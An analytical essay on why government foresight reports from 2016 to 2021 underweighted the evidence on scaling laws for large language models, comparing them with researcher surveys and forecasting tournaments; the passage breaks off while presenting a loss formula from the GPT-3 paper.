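# Why government foresight before 2022 underweighted the scaling of large language models

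## What scaling is and what government foresight does

Government foresight is official work that explores possible futures to inform policy. It includes long-range outlooks from intelligence agencies and science offices, expert panels that ministries commission, and advisory commissions that report to a legislature. Between 2019 and 2021, many of these bodies wrote about artificial intelligence (AI). Over the same years, researchers published evidence that large language models, one kind of AI system, improved in a regular and measurable way as developers made them bigger and trained them with more computing power. Most official reports left this evidence out or mentioned it without drawing a conclusion. They underweighted scaling, meaning they gave it less probability or attention than the evidence available at the time supported.

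The claim that government foresight underweighted scaling before 2022 is a criticism of people who could not know what came later. Whether it is fair depends on what researchers had shown by each date and how much a careful official could have concluded from it.

### Predicting the next piece of text

A large language model is a neural network that learns, from very large amounts of text, to predict the next piece of text. The network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the network assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training software then checks which token actually came next and adjusts the parameters to make that token slightly more probable. It repeats this over billions of tokens. Developers could train on so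 much text because the next token serves as the correct answer, so nobody has to label the data.

The task sounds narrow, but good prediction draws on a lot. Completing "the capital of Australia is" takes some geography, and completing a worked sum takes arithmetic. A model that predicts well can therefore do many language tasks, provided the user phrases the task as text to continue. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describes modern AI as mostly a matter of harnessing what comes out of this one process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. (Jakub Pachocki is chief scientist at OpenAI, the company that built the GPT models.)

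Researchers score the predictions with a number called the loss, where lower is better. If the model gave the correct token a probability *p*, the loss on that token is −ln *p*. The model's loss is the average of these values over text it did not see in training. A loss of 2.3 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 10%, since e^−2.3 ≈ 0.10.

Training compute is the total number of calculations used to train a model. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) approximates it as six calculations per parameter for each token of training text. Two of the six, a multiplication and an addition, are used to make the prediction, and the other four are used to work backwards through the network to adjust it. Training a model with 1.5 billion parameters on one pass through 23 billion tokens therefore takes about 2 × 10^20 calculations,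 or nearly two and a half days on a machine that does 10^15 calculations a second.

### The public record from 2017 to 2020

Scaling means making a model better by increasing its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. A scaling law is a fitted formula for how a model's prediction error falls as one of these grows.

Broad evidence for such formulas was public by December 2017. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) at Baidu, the Chinese internet company, tested leading models for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They trained each model on a small slice of its data, then kept enlarging the slice, roughly doubling it each time and finding the best model size again, across two or three orders of magnitude. The experiments took about 50 years of processor time. In all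 four fields the error followed a power law, which is a straight line on a chart with logarithmic axes, so each doubling of the data cut the error by the same proportion. The exponents lay between −0.07 and −0.35, which means a doubling cut the error by between about 5% and 22%. Better model designs lowered the line but did not make it steeper.

The finding about design was perhaps the most useful one for a forecaster. New designs often depend, as Hestness and colleagues put it, on "unreliable epiphany", whereas a company can buy data and computing power.

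OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. It had 1.5 billion parameters and could continue a prompt for several coherent paragraphs, so anyone could judge it by reading its output, but it came without a formula for predicting error from model size. That September, *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) addressed this gap in earlier work, which had found that error followed a power law in the amount of data but offered no way to predict the error of a model of a given size.

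Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, filled that gap for language models in January 2020. They trained networks ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. When data and training time were ample, the loss *L* depended on the number of parameters *N* as

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076, with N_c ≈ 8.8 × 10^13.

They fitted formulas of the same shape for the amount of data and for training compute:

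| What grows | Exponent | Cut in loss from doubling it | Cut in loss from a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 5% | 16% |
| Training data | 0.095 | 6% | 20% |
| Training compute, well spent | 0.050 | 3% | 11% |

Each line holds only if the other ingredients are not in short supply. Returns diminish, since each further 5% reduction in loss takes another doubling, but the trends ran over several orders of magnitude and did not bend at the upper end. Varying the network's proportions by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few percent. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that their results "strongly suggest that larger models will continue to perform better", and they advised developers to put most of any new computing power into model size. With ten times the computing power, they recommended a model about five times larger and only about twice the data.

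GPT-3 followed in May 2020 with 175 billion parameters. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes models of that size to the advice to increase model size faster than training data. GPT-3 also showed few-shot learning to an extent that earlier models had not. A user could type a few examples of a new task into the prompt, and the model would do the task without retraining.

The formula predicts how much the loss falls from GPT-2 to GPT-3. The number of parameters grew from 1.5 billion to 175 billion, a factor of about 117. Raising 117 to the power −0.076 gives 0.70, so the predicted loss falls by about 30%. With the fitted constant included, the loss falls from about 2.30 to about 1.60, and the probability that the model typically gives to the correct token rises from 10% to 20%. These levels are rough because they depend on how text is split into tokens, and because the formula assumes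 unlimited data and leaves out some parameters that the headline sizes may include. The ratio is more reliable because the constant cancels out. Anyone who had read the January paper could have done this calculation for a hypothetical model of 175 billion parameters four months before GPT-3 appeared.

The same paper contained reasons for caution. Text is partly unpredictable, so the loss cannot fall to zero and the trends have to level off somewhere. Kaplan and colleagues also found that two of their formulas contradicted each other at around 10^12 parameters (give or take a factor of ten), and concluded that the laws must fail at or before that point. GPT-3 was already about a sixth of that size. They also had no theory of why the laws held, and admitted that this made it hard to know when to trust them. Five years later, *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still called that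 question unclear. An official in 2020 therefore had good grounds to doubt that the trends would continue through several more hundredfold increases, but much weaker grounds to doubt the next one or two.

### Why a predictable loss leaves abilities open

A 30% lower loss is not enough to determine whether the model can add, translate or write a program. Kaplan and colleagues made this point by comparing it to economic growth, where the total rises smoothly but doesn't show which inventions contributed to it.

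Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) quantify the problem in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*. They worked at Anthropic, one of the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models of their time. Their clearest example is three-digit addition in the GPT-3 family. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right, while the model with 13 billion got 8% right and the one with 175 billion got 80%. Someone who had watched only the smaller models would have seen little improvement in accuracy over several orders of magnitude of growth, and might well have concluded that language models do not learn arithmetic.

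Ganguli and colleagues explain how a particular ability can jump while the loss falls smoothly. The loss is an average over all the text, and any one task accounts for only a tiny part of it. Daily weather is harder to predict than the seasonal average for much the same reason. The researchers do not claim to know when or why a particular ability will jump.

The jump in addition scores may come partly from the marking, which counts a sum as correct only if every digit is correct. Suppose, for simplicity, that answers have three digits and that the model's chances of getting each one right are independent. Scores of 1%, 8% and 80% then correspond to about 22%, 43% and 93% accuracy per digit, a much steadier climb. But marking cannot be the full explanation, because Gopher, a model from the London laboratory DeepMind, made a similar leap on a multiple-choice test where guessing yields 25%.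 Versions with under 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, and the full model, with 280 billion, scored 60%.

A second difficulty is that nobody knows what to test for. A language model accepts any text as input, so an ability can go unnoticed until someone happens to ask for it. Ganguli and colleagues give the example of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game that ran on GPT-3. Its players found that with the right prompts they could get the game to discuss any subject.

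The trend was still useful to a forecaster. Ganguli and colleagues also stress that lower loss on average accompanies better performance across many tasks, and that predictable returns make very large training runs a safer investment. In 2020 an official could reasonably have written that language models would become more broadly capable, that companies would probably pay for the next steps, and that some of the new abilities would come as a surprise. The official could not have listed those abilities with dates. The paper by Ganguli and colleagues appeared in February 2022, too late for the reports discussed here, but its addition results came from the GPT-3 paper of May 2020.

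### How far scaling has explained progress since

Scaling turned out to explain much of the progress in language models, but the 2020 rule for dividing a computing budget between model size and training data needed correcting. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind used their model, Chinchilla, to show that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Size and data should grow in about equal proportion, so a tenfold budget calls for a little over three times as much of each. The correction also somewhat weakens the case for the breakdown in scaling that Kaplan and colleagues had expected near 10^12 parameters, because they based that prediction on the slow growth of data under the old rule.

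The larger complication is that developers keep training a model after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. In a second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Pretraining loss does not reflect this stage at all. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, measured on OpenAI's own test text, so these figures cannot be compared with those from 2020. The loss then barely moved for almost three years, although the models became far more useful. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and from models that reason at length before they answer. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting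 a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

Jared Kaplan, who co-led the 2020 study, is now chief science officer of Anthropic. In December, Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress (better methods rather than more computing power) had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports an example from Kaplan's data: three successive Claude models had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities.

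This doesn't necessarily vindicate those who ignored scaling in 2020, because the effects of better methods and more computing power are hard to separate. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many improved methods help much only in large training runs. In his invented example, a technique might save 10% at 10^20 calculations and make training four times as efficient at 10^25. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that finding the methods also takes computing power, because researchers have to run experiments to learn which ideas work. A reader who took the 2020 evidence seriously would have been right about the direction but would have had an incomplete account of the causes.

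By late 2026, language models carry out software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved long-open problems in mathematics. According to Willison (2026), in *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, coding agents became reliable enough for everyday use in November 2025.

### How a foresight report comes about

People who write foresight reports seldom do original research on the technologies they cover. They collect, sift and summarize what others know, usually to look ten or twenty years ahead. AI may get a few pages in a report that also covers demography and climate. Procedures differ between organizations, but most reports go through a similar sequence.

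Government foresight begins with horizon scanning, the systematic search for early signs of change. Staff read journals, news, patents and other governments' reports, and log whatever might matter. The evidence on language models came out mainly in preprints (papers posted online before peer review) and announcements on company websites, so a scan limited to journals and official statistics could easily miss it.

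The team then consults experts through interviews, workshops or surveys. One common format is the Delphi survey, which runs over several rounds so that experts can see an anonymous summary of one another's answers and revise their own. Consultation helps generalists tell a serious development from a fashionable one. The result also depends on which experts the team invites, and in 2020 specialists disagreed sharply about how far scaling would go.

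When drafting, the team reduces this material to a few themes or to a set of scenarios, which are internally consistent stories about how the future might unfold. This leaves out a great deal, and a trend may get only half a sentence or lose the number that made it informative. Senior officials and other departments then review the draft for clearance. They ask for support for claims that look open to challenge, and sometimes want milder wording. Finally, the body publishes the report, often many months after the team stopped taking in new evidence.

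A development such as scaling can fall out of this process at four steps, and it helps to keep them apart.

1. Noticing. The authors have to know that the development exists. Traces of this are easy to find in a finished report: a mention of GPT-2 or GPT-3, say, or a remark that models improve as they grow.
2. Extrapolating. The authors have to ask where the trend leads by the end of the period they cover. A report can describe GPT-3 accurately and still treat it as a finished product, when the published formula gave an estimate for a model a hundred times larger.
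3. Weighing. The authors have to decide how likely the extrapolation is and how much it would matter, compared with everything else that competes for space. An outcome with a probability of one in five can deserve a scenario of its own if its effects would be large.
4. Advising. Someone has to turn the judgment into a proposal, such as asking an agency to track training compute or to test new models as they appear.

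The steps depend on one another, which makes it harder to tell which one failed. If a report contains no advice on language models, its authors may never have heard of the scaling results, or they may have studied them and judged them unimportant. A wider scan would help only in the first case. Where drafts and minutes are not public, the finished report is often the only evidence, and it shows what its authors left out more clearly than why.

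A fair test of a foresight report uses only what was public when it was written. A team that finished its draft at the end of 2019 could have known the Baidu results and GPT-2, but it had no scaling law for large language models to cite. From February 2020 it could have cited the formula, and from June also GPT-3. Chinchilla and the paper by Ganguli and colleagues came too late to count, as did everything that models have done since. The outcome doesn't count either, so a report from early 2021 that gave continued scaling a modest probability, and explained why, would pass even if progress had stopped the following year.

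## What the foresight reports said about AI

Several official reports came out too early for their authors to have known about the scaling law or GPT-3. The US National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2040* came out later, in March 2021, fourteen months after Kaplan and colleagues published the scaling law and ten months after GPT-3. The council writes long-range analysis for the US intelligence community. The report was the seventh in a series it has published every four years since 1997, early in each presidential term, on how the world might change over the next two decades.

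The authors kept revising until shortly before publication. They put deaths from COVID-19 at more than 2.5 million "as of early 2021". Their technology chapter discusses the rapid development of effective vaccines, so they must have revised it after the trial results of late 2020, about six months after GPT-3 was released.

### Global Trends 2040

The National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2040*, a report of more than 140 pages, devoted two pages of its technology chapter to AI. It predicted that AI would benefit almost every aspect of life by 2040, through better healthcare, safer transport, personalized education, better everyday software and larger harvests. It also predicted that AI would transform almost all industries, eliminate some jobs while creating others, and make teams of people and machines common. Organizations would need huge quantities of data, and those already investing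 in ways to collect and classify it would have an advantage. People would have to give up more privacy, and authoritarian governments would probably use the extra data to monitor their populations. The report also discussed how far people should stay involved in machines' decisions, and predicted that AI would improve existing weapons and defences.

The list is sensible, and much of it still reads well. But it required no knowledge of language models, and a well-informed official could have written nearly all of it in 2018. The remark about classifying data even draws attention away from language models, which train on unlabelled text.

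A chart in the same pages shows the development of machine intelligence from 1970 to 2060. It runs from antilock brakes and aircraft autopilots through spam filters, voice recognition and facial recognition to autonomous vehicles. These are all narrow AI, which performs one specific task. Beyond them, the chart shows artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to match people across the full range of mental tasks, with the note "AGI emergence and capability are unclear".

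GPT-3 fits neither of the two categories on this chart. It fell far short of people in many respects, but its few-shot learning meant that it wasn't narrow either. A reader given only these categories would naturally picture the AI of 2040 as a larger collection of single-purpose systems, plus a remote possibility of something like a human mind. The evidence from 2020 suggested a third possibility, general-purpose systems that were good at some tasks, poor at others, and likely to improve as companies made them larger.

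The report's technology chapter, executive summary and population chapter do not mention language models, GPT-2, GPT-3 or machines that write text. The closest they come is a warning that deep fakes (realistic fake video or audio) and other synthetic media could mislead people on a scale far beyond current disinformation. The technology chapter also does not mention growth in training compute. The report lists better data and greater computing capability, two of the three ingredients of scaling, among the developments that make AI possible, but it gives no figures for either and does not discuss how capable AI might become as both increased.

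The same chapter does project other trends. It cites an estimate that the number of connected devices would rise from 10 billion in 2018 to 64 billion by 2025, and projects that it will eventually reach the trillions. It also says that new mobile networks could support a million devices per square kilometre, compared with 60,000 at the time, and that biotechnology might affect 20% of global economic activity by 2040. The device estimate implies growth of about 30% a year, whereas OpenAI's largest published model had grown by a factor of 117 in fifteen months, and a published formula linked that growth to a measure of performance.

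Biotechnology also gets much more detailed treatment than AI. A full-page table lists the benefits and risks of ten applications, including printed body parts and data storage in DNA. So neither a shortage of space nor a general dislike of projections can fully explain the gap in the AI pages.

The report treats AI as a serious force in the economy and in war. Its chapter on population even suggests that AI could put pressure on earnings in some highly paid professions, which goes beyond the familiar prediction that machines will replace routine labour. Near the end of the technology chapter, the report lists "runaway AI" alongside engineered pandemics, nanotechnology weapons and nuclear war as a low-probability threat that could damage life on a global scale. But it does not explain how AI might run away or connect the danger to the AGI on its chart.

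The website summaries of the five scenarios in the National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2040* also do not mention AI. *Global Trends 2040* builds its scenarios around three questions: how severe global challenges become, how states and other actors engage with the world, and what states prioritize. In one scenario, public-private partnerships in democracies drive rapid technological progress, which raises incomes. None of the three questions is about how fast technology advances, although fast and slow progress in AI would lead to very different worlds by 2040.

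The National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends* states in its foreword that it does not advocate policy positions. Policy advice, the last of the four steps, was therefore outside its scope, and leaving it out was not a failing.

The foreword also partly justifies the other omissions, explaining that the report concentrates on trends that would last for decades and says less about near-term issues. The scaling evidence mostly concerned the next few years, since Kaplan and colleagues expected their formulas to fail not far beyond the size of GPT-3. That is a good reason not to forecast what language models would do in 2040, but a weaker reason to leave them out altogether, because a large advance by 2025 would change the starting point for the fifteen years after it.

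### Reports from before GPT-3

Older reports deserve a more lenient reading. The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *AI in the UK* (2018) came out in April 2018, ten months before OpenAI announced GPT-2. The Lords had set up the committee in June 2017 to consider the economic, ethical and social implications of advances in AI, so its task was to study the effects of progress more than its speed. According to UK Parliament's *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords Committee* (2018), the members concluded that AI could give the economy a major boost, and that the best way to do this was to put ethics at the centre of its development and use. The Baidu study of scaling appeared while the committee was working, but one preprint about error rates would have given it little basis for predicting anything about language models.

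The Japanese government's Delphi survey of 2019 also preceded the scaling law for language models.

The European Strategy and Policy Analysis System (ESPAS), a joint foresight project of the EU institutions, published *Global Trends to 2030* (Gaub, 2019) in April 2019. GPT-2 had been public for two months by then, but the report came from a year-long consultation. *Global Trends to 2030* opens its discussion of technology with the claim that "machine intelligence is beginning to rival human intelligence", but the pages that follow offer little support for it. They list AI alongside connected devices, robotics, wearables and 3D printing, and predict that machines will take over repetitive and mechanical work. The report includes drivers, mail sorters and telephone operators among the occupations most at risk, and expects the labour market to change incrementally.

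Gaub reproduces a comparison of several estimates to show how far experts disagreed about automation. One estimate was that 47% of US employment was at risk, while another was that 14% of jobs in the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) were highly automatable. Both were based on which existing occupations machines could perform, and neither measured how quickly machines were improving. A separate chart gives expected dates for various technologies, including 2025 for AI in white-collar jobs and 2026 for driverless cars, but these came from a 2015 survey of technology executives and experts. The passages on technology do not mention language models.

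Gaub wrote in the introduction that simple extrapolation "would not be foresight", because the unknown part of the future lies in new developments and unexpected interactions between trends. She allowed extrapolation for megatrends such as climate change and population, where decades of data make a trend more reliable. She put technology in a less certain category, catalysts, which move faster and can speed up or slow down other trends. This is a sensible way to sort evidence, but it works against a trend like scaling, which covered a huge range of model sizes but very few years.

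NATO published *Science & Technology Trends 2020-2040* (Reding and Eaton, 2020) in March 2020, two months after the scaling law and two months before GPT-3. The report, written for the alliance's Science & Technology Organization, covered eight fields and drew on workshops, other foresight studies and a network of more than 6,000 scientists, analysts and engineers. It also drew on the organization's short technology summaries from February 2019, the month GPT-2 was released.

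Reding and Eaton's appendix on AI is more technical than anything in the American or European outlook, and also more sceptical. They described strong investment and many practical applications, but saw "early indications that AI research is reaching a plateau". They cited several authors who feared another AI winter, a period of slow growth and disappointment like those that had followed earlier booms. They thought AI was unlikely to reach human-level general intelligence within 20 years.

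Reding and Eaton also thought the field needed new and more general algorithms to keep its momentum. They saw the dependence on large, carefully prepared datasets as both a strength and a weakness, and they highlighted research into systems that learn from smaller ones. The Baidu results suggested instead that more data was the dependable route to better performance. Reding and Eaton also expected natural conversation with machines to require fundamental research into speech and meaning, along with ways to build common sense into systems in advance. They did not consider that much of this might come from training one model to predict text.

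Reding and Eaton anticipated the applications of language models better than the technology itself. The appendix does not mention language models, but short "conjecture cards" at its end imagine systems that write fake news reports and social media posts in response to live events, and a virtual adviser that offers commanders human-like reasoning. Elsewhere, Reding and Eaton suggest that AI could speed up scientific discovery and help develop further AI.

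Reding and Eaton could not have known about GPT-3, and a preprint from January 2020 almost certainly came too late for a report published in March. It is fairer to criticize their view of a plateau. That view was reasonable and had published support, but the Baidu study and GPT-2 were evidence against it, and they do not weigh that evidence in the appendix.

### The reports compared

A comparison by date should include four other documents. The White House published a report on AI in October 2016, and JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists who advise the US government, published one in January 2017. The US National Security Commission on AI delivered its final report in March 2021, and the UK government published its National AI Strategy that September.

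| Report | Published | Newest scaling evidence its authors could have used |
|---|---|---|
| White House | October 2016 | None of the studies from 2017 onwards |
| JASON | January 2017 | None of the studies from 2017 onwards |
| House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence | April 2018 | Baidu study |
| Gaub, for ESPAS | April 2019 | GPT-2, two months old |
| Japanese Delphi survey | 2019 | GPT-2, depending on the month |
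| Reding and Eaton, for NATO | March 2020 | Scaling law, two months old |
| National Intelligence Council | March 2021 | Scaling law and GPT-3 |
| National Security Commission on AI | March 2021 | Scaling law and GPT-3 |
| UK National AI Strategy | September 2021 | Scaling law and GPT-3 |

Only the last three reports allow a full test of the claim that government foresight underweighted the scaling of language models. The earlier reports came out before the decisive evidence, so they can show existing habits of thought but not that anyone ignored that evidence.

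The table below applies the four steps to the three outlooks that discuss AI alongside many other subjects. The column on noticing covers the technology chapter of the American report, the AI appendix of the NATO report and the technology passages of the European report.

| Report | Noticing | Extrapolating | Weighing | Advising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaub (2019) | AI and robots, but no language models | Incremental change in jobs | Technology as one of several catalysts, with climate the top priority | Raises retraining, investment and digital ethics as policy questions |
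| Reding and Eaton (2020) | Chatbots, deep fakes and language processing, but no language models | Possible plateau, with AGI unlikely within 20 years | Potentially revolutionary for the military by about 2030 | Research into new algorithms and cooperation between people and machines |
| National Intelligence Council (2021) | Deep fakes and single-task systems, but no language models | Wide adoption by 2040, with AGI "unclear" | Large effects on industry and war, but no scenario summary about AI | Outside its purpose |

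The three reports differed in their views of AI progress. Gaub wrote that machines were beginning to rival people, Reding and Eaton suspected that research was slowing down, and the American report left the question open. All three gave figures for things related to AI. Gaub gave the size of the market for digital technologies (2.2 trillion euros by 2025), Reding and Eaton gave the expected growth of the world's data (about 60% a year), and the American report gave the number of connected devices. None of them included a measure of how well AI systems performed and how fast that was changing. Scaling laws provided such a measure for language models, although many other claims also competed for space in a general report.

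### What evidence exists on causes

Explanations of why the reports underweighted scaling rely on documents, testimony and commentary rather than on a systematic study of how the reports were produced. Such a study would require comparing drafts, reading reviewers' comments and interviewing the people involved. The available evidence is less direct, and some of it fits several explanations equally well.

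Statements about method are among the more useful documents because they were written before anyone knew how AI would develop. The foreword to the National Intelligence Council's *GT 2040* describes conversations with academics from many disciplines, high school students in Washington, civil society organizations in Africa, business leaders in Asia and environmental groups in South America. The *GT 2040 Acknowledgements* thank fourteen organizations for research and commissioned assessments. Most are think tanks or forecasting firms, such as the Brookings Institution, RAND and Oxford Economics, and none is a frontier AI lab.

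The list of contributors doesn't show whether the authors spoke to anyone who understood language models. In the technology chapter, the authors say they chose AI, biotechnology and advanced materials as subjects after consulting "technology leaders", whom they do not name. Those leaders may have included people from frontier labs. They may also have discussed GPT-3 at length, and the authors may have judged it too uncertain or too technical for the final text.

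Testimony could fill some of these gaps, but people who explain their decisions years later do so with hindsight. Critics also write with hindsight, and they usually pick a report because it missed something, so their examples are of little help in judging how common the failure was.

Comparing successive editions also has limits. ESPAS's *Artificial intelligence, quantum and cybersecurity by 2040* recalls that the project's 2024 outlook found that AI could be the biggest technological disruptor for Europe since the Second World War, whereas the 2019 edition had expected incremental change. Because ChatGPT was released between the two editions, the comparison shows that the assessment changed but not whether the people who wrote the earlier one had lacked information, expert advice or the confidence to act on it. In August 2025, ODNI, the office of the US intelligence director, announced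 a reorganization that closed the Strategic Futures Group, the unit that produced *Global Trends*. ODNI's *Fact Sheet* (2025) accused the group of breaking professional standards to promote a political agenda in its draft of the 2025 edition.

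## What forecasters outside government expected

Most of the researchers, prize forecasters and essayists whose predictions from before 2022 are on record also expected too little from scaling. Problems specific to government, such as slow clearance and a shortage of in-house experts, can explain why official reports underweighted scaling only to the extent that people outside government did better with the same public evidence.

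### Surveys of machine learning researchers

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the first of a series of surveys. In May and June 2016, the team invited 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 of them (21%) replied. About 82% worked in academia. The main question was when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Taken together, respondents gave this a 10% chance within nine years and a 50% chance within 45 years, by 2061.

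Grace and colleagues also asked small random groups when AI would manage each of 32 narrower tasks. One task was to write an essay for a high-school history class that would earn high grades and pass a plagiarism detector. The 42 people who got this question gave AI even odds of doing it within 9.6 years, by 2026. The corresponding estimates were 8.2 years for writing simple sorting programs in Python and 33 years for writing a bestselling novel.

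*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar survey, run mostly in September and October 2019, between GPT-2 and GPT-3. It is the closest in time to the official outlooks. The paper analyses forecasts from 296 researchers, who together gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2060. The 2016 answers, recalculated in the same way, gave 2058, so the date had barely moved, although the new definition was easier to meet (more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, instead of every task). But the date for AI writing a bestselling novel moved from 2059 to 2034, and the dates for 13 of 18 narrower tasks moved closer.

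Each of those task dates comes from only about 37 forecasts, and whether the changes were statistically significant depended on the test. Still, Zhang and colleagues thought that recent advances in language processing might explain the shift in the date for novels. They found no significant correlation between respondents' dates for the narrower tasks and their dates for human-level AI. The surveyed researchers had apparently noticed that machines were getting better with text but had not applied this to their forecasts of human-level AI.

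Between June and August 2022, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* repeated the 2016 survey's questions with few changes. 738 people responded, a rate of 17%. They put even odds on human-level AI by 2059, a date the organizers later restated as 2060. The date had moved by one year in the six years since the first survey, during which GPT-2, the scaling law, GPT-3 and Chinchilla had appeared.

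Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, set the answers from 2016 and 2022 side by side and judged when AI had actually reached each milestone. The language tasks look like this:

| Task | Median date given in 2016 | Median date given in 2022 | Reached, in Alexander's judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Simple algorithms in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
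| Factual questions with a short answer | 2021 | 2026–27 | 2022 |
| Open-ended factual questions | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Bestselling novel | 2046 | 2032 | Not yet |

(Alexander used median answers. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, which is why their 2016 date for the essay is 2026 and his is 2023.)

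The 2016 group did well. Across all 32 tasks, Alexander counted six that came earlier than the median date and six that came later. The 2022 group did badly, even though it had seen GPT-3. Nine milestones had been reached by the time Alexander wrote, all before the date that group gave, and eight fell outside its 90% confidence range. The group's median forecast was that a poker program would beat top professionals in 2027, although one had already done so in 2019. Respondents also expected to wait between four and ten years for five tasks that ChatGPT managed a few months after the survey closed.

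Alexander suspects that many respondents had no model of progress and named a number of years that sounded reasonable. Someone who always says "about six years" can be right in one survey and wrong in the next. The data partly support this, because the median predicted date for tasks moved three years later in the six years between the surveys. If so, the good result of 2016 was partly luck. Levermore (2023) also scored the 2016 predictions and found that AI had progressed faster than predicted in text and code, and slower in games and robotics.

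Opinion shifted only after ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023. Respondents gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the previous survey. The new survey drew on six publication venues rather than two, but this did not appear to affect the answers much.

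None of these dates deserves much weight on its own. When Grace and colleagues asked in 2023 about automating every *occupation* instead of every *task*, the even-odds date was 2116, almost 70 years later, though the two events are nearly the same. The median respondent also spent 16 minutes on the whole questionnaire. But asking similar people the same question several years apart does show whether opinion changed, and it hardly changed between 2016 and 2022. In 2020, Reding and Eaton judged for NATO that general intelligence was unlikely within 20 years, which would have been an ordinary answer in any of these surveys.

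### Forecasters with prizes and track records

Competitive forecasters may be a better standard of comparison than researchers in a hurry. In 2021, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasters through Hypermind, a competitive forecasting platform, to predict the best score that any AI system would reach on four benchmarks. Two of these, MATH and MMLU, tested abilities that matter for language models. MATH is a set of problems from mathematics competitions, and MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects up to postgraduate level.

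| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Best result by June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | about 13% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57% | about 68% |

Steinhardt's review of the results, *AI forecasting one year in*, found that the forecasters had given very little probability to results as high as these two. They did somewhat better on the other two benchmarks, which tested vision. Steinhardt argued that the typical machine learning researcher would have done even worse, but had no predictions recorded in advance to prove it.

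Two things partly excuse these errors. One contestant pointed out that Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter, and thought a wider one might well have rescued the MMLU forecast, but very probably not the MATH forecast. Another reader noted that the only MATH scores at the time were from GPT-2 and GPT-3, without two techniques that later helped a great deal: having the model write out its reasoning step by step, and taking the most common answer from many attempts. The error on MATH was therefore partly a failure to foresee better methods, which even someone who fully believed in the scaling law could have made.

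The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, ran a larger tournament in 2022 with subject experts and "superforecasters", generalists with outstanding forecasting records. In his second review, *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt scored the participants alongside Hypermind and Metaculus, a crowd forecasting site, and conceded that he and the experts he had talked to in 2021 had underestimated progress. When the institute checked its near-term questions in 2025, it found that the tournament's subject experts had underestimated AI progress and that the superforecasters had underestimated it even more.

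Steinhardt's contest began after the National Intelligence Council had published *Global Trends 2040*, and the institute's began after the period covered by this report, so neither shows what people thought in 2019 or 2020. But the results make the officials' underestimates more understandable, because the contestants had more evidence, narrower questions and a reason to be accurate, and their forecasts were still too low.

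AI may simply be hard to forecast. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, in which the crowd beat a simple statistical rule by a smaller margin on the 56 AI questions than on questions in general, though the site may have picked harder questions about AI. The tendency to forecast too low continued after 2022. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026*, a forecaster who follows AI closely reports that a mid-January prediction about software tasks already looked clearly too conservative by early March.

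### The people who drew the line further

The best-known extrapolation is *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay that the independent writer Gwern Branwen began in 2020 in response to GPT-3. The hypothesis is that intelligence comes from simple networks and simple learning rules, applied at a large enough scale. On this view, researchers do not have to design reasoning or common sense into a system. A network trained to predict varied enough text will eventually learn to reason, because reasoning is the most efficient way to predict it.

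Branwen took a formula from the GPT-3 paper that relates loss to training compute *C*, measured in days of work by a machine doing 10^15 calculations a second:

L = 2.57 × C^−0.048

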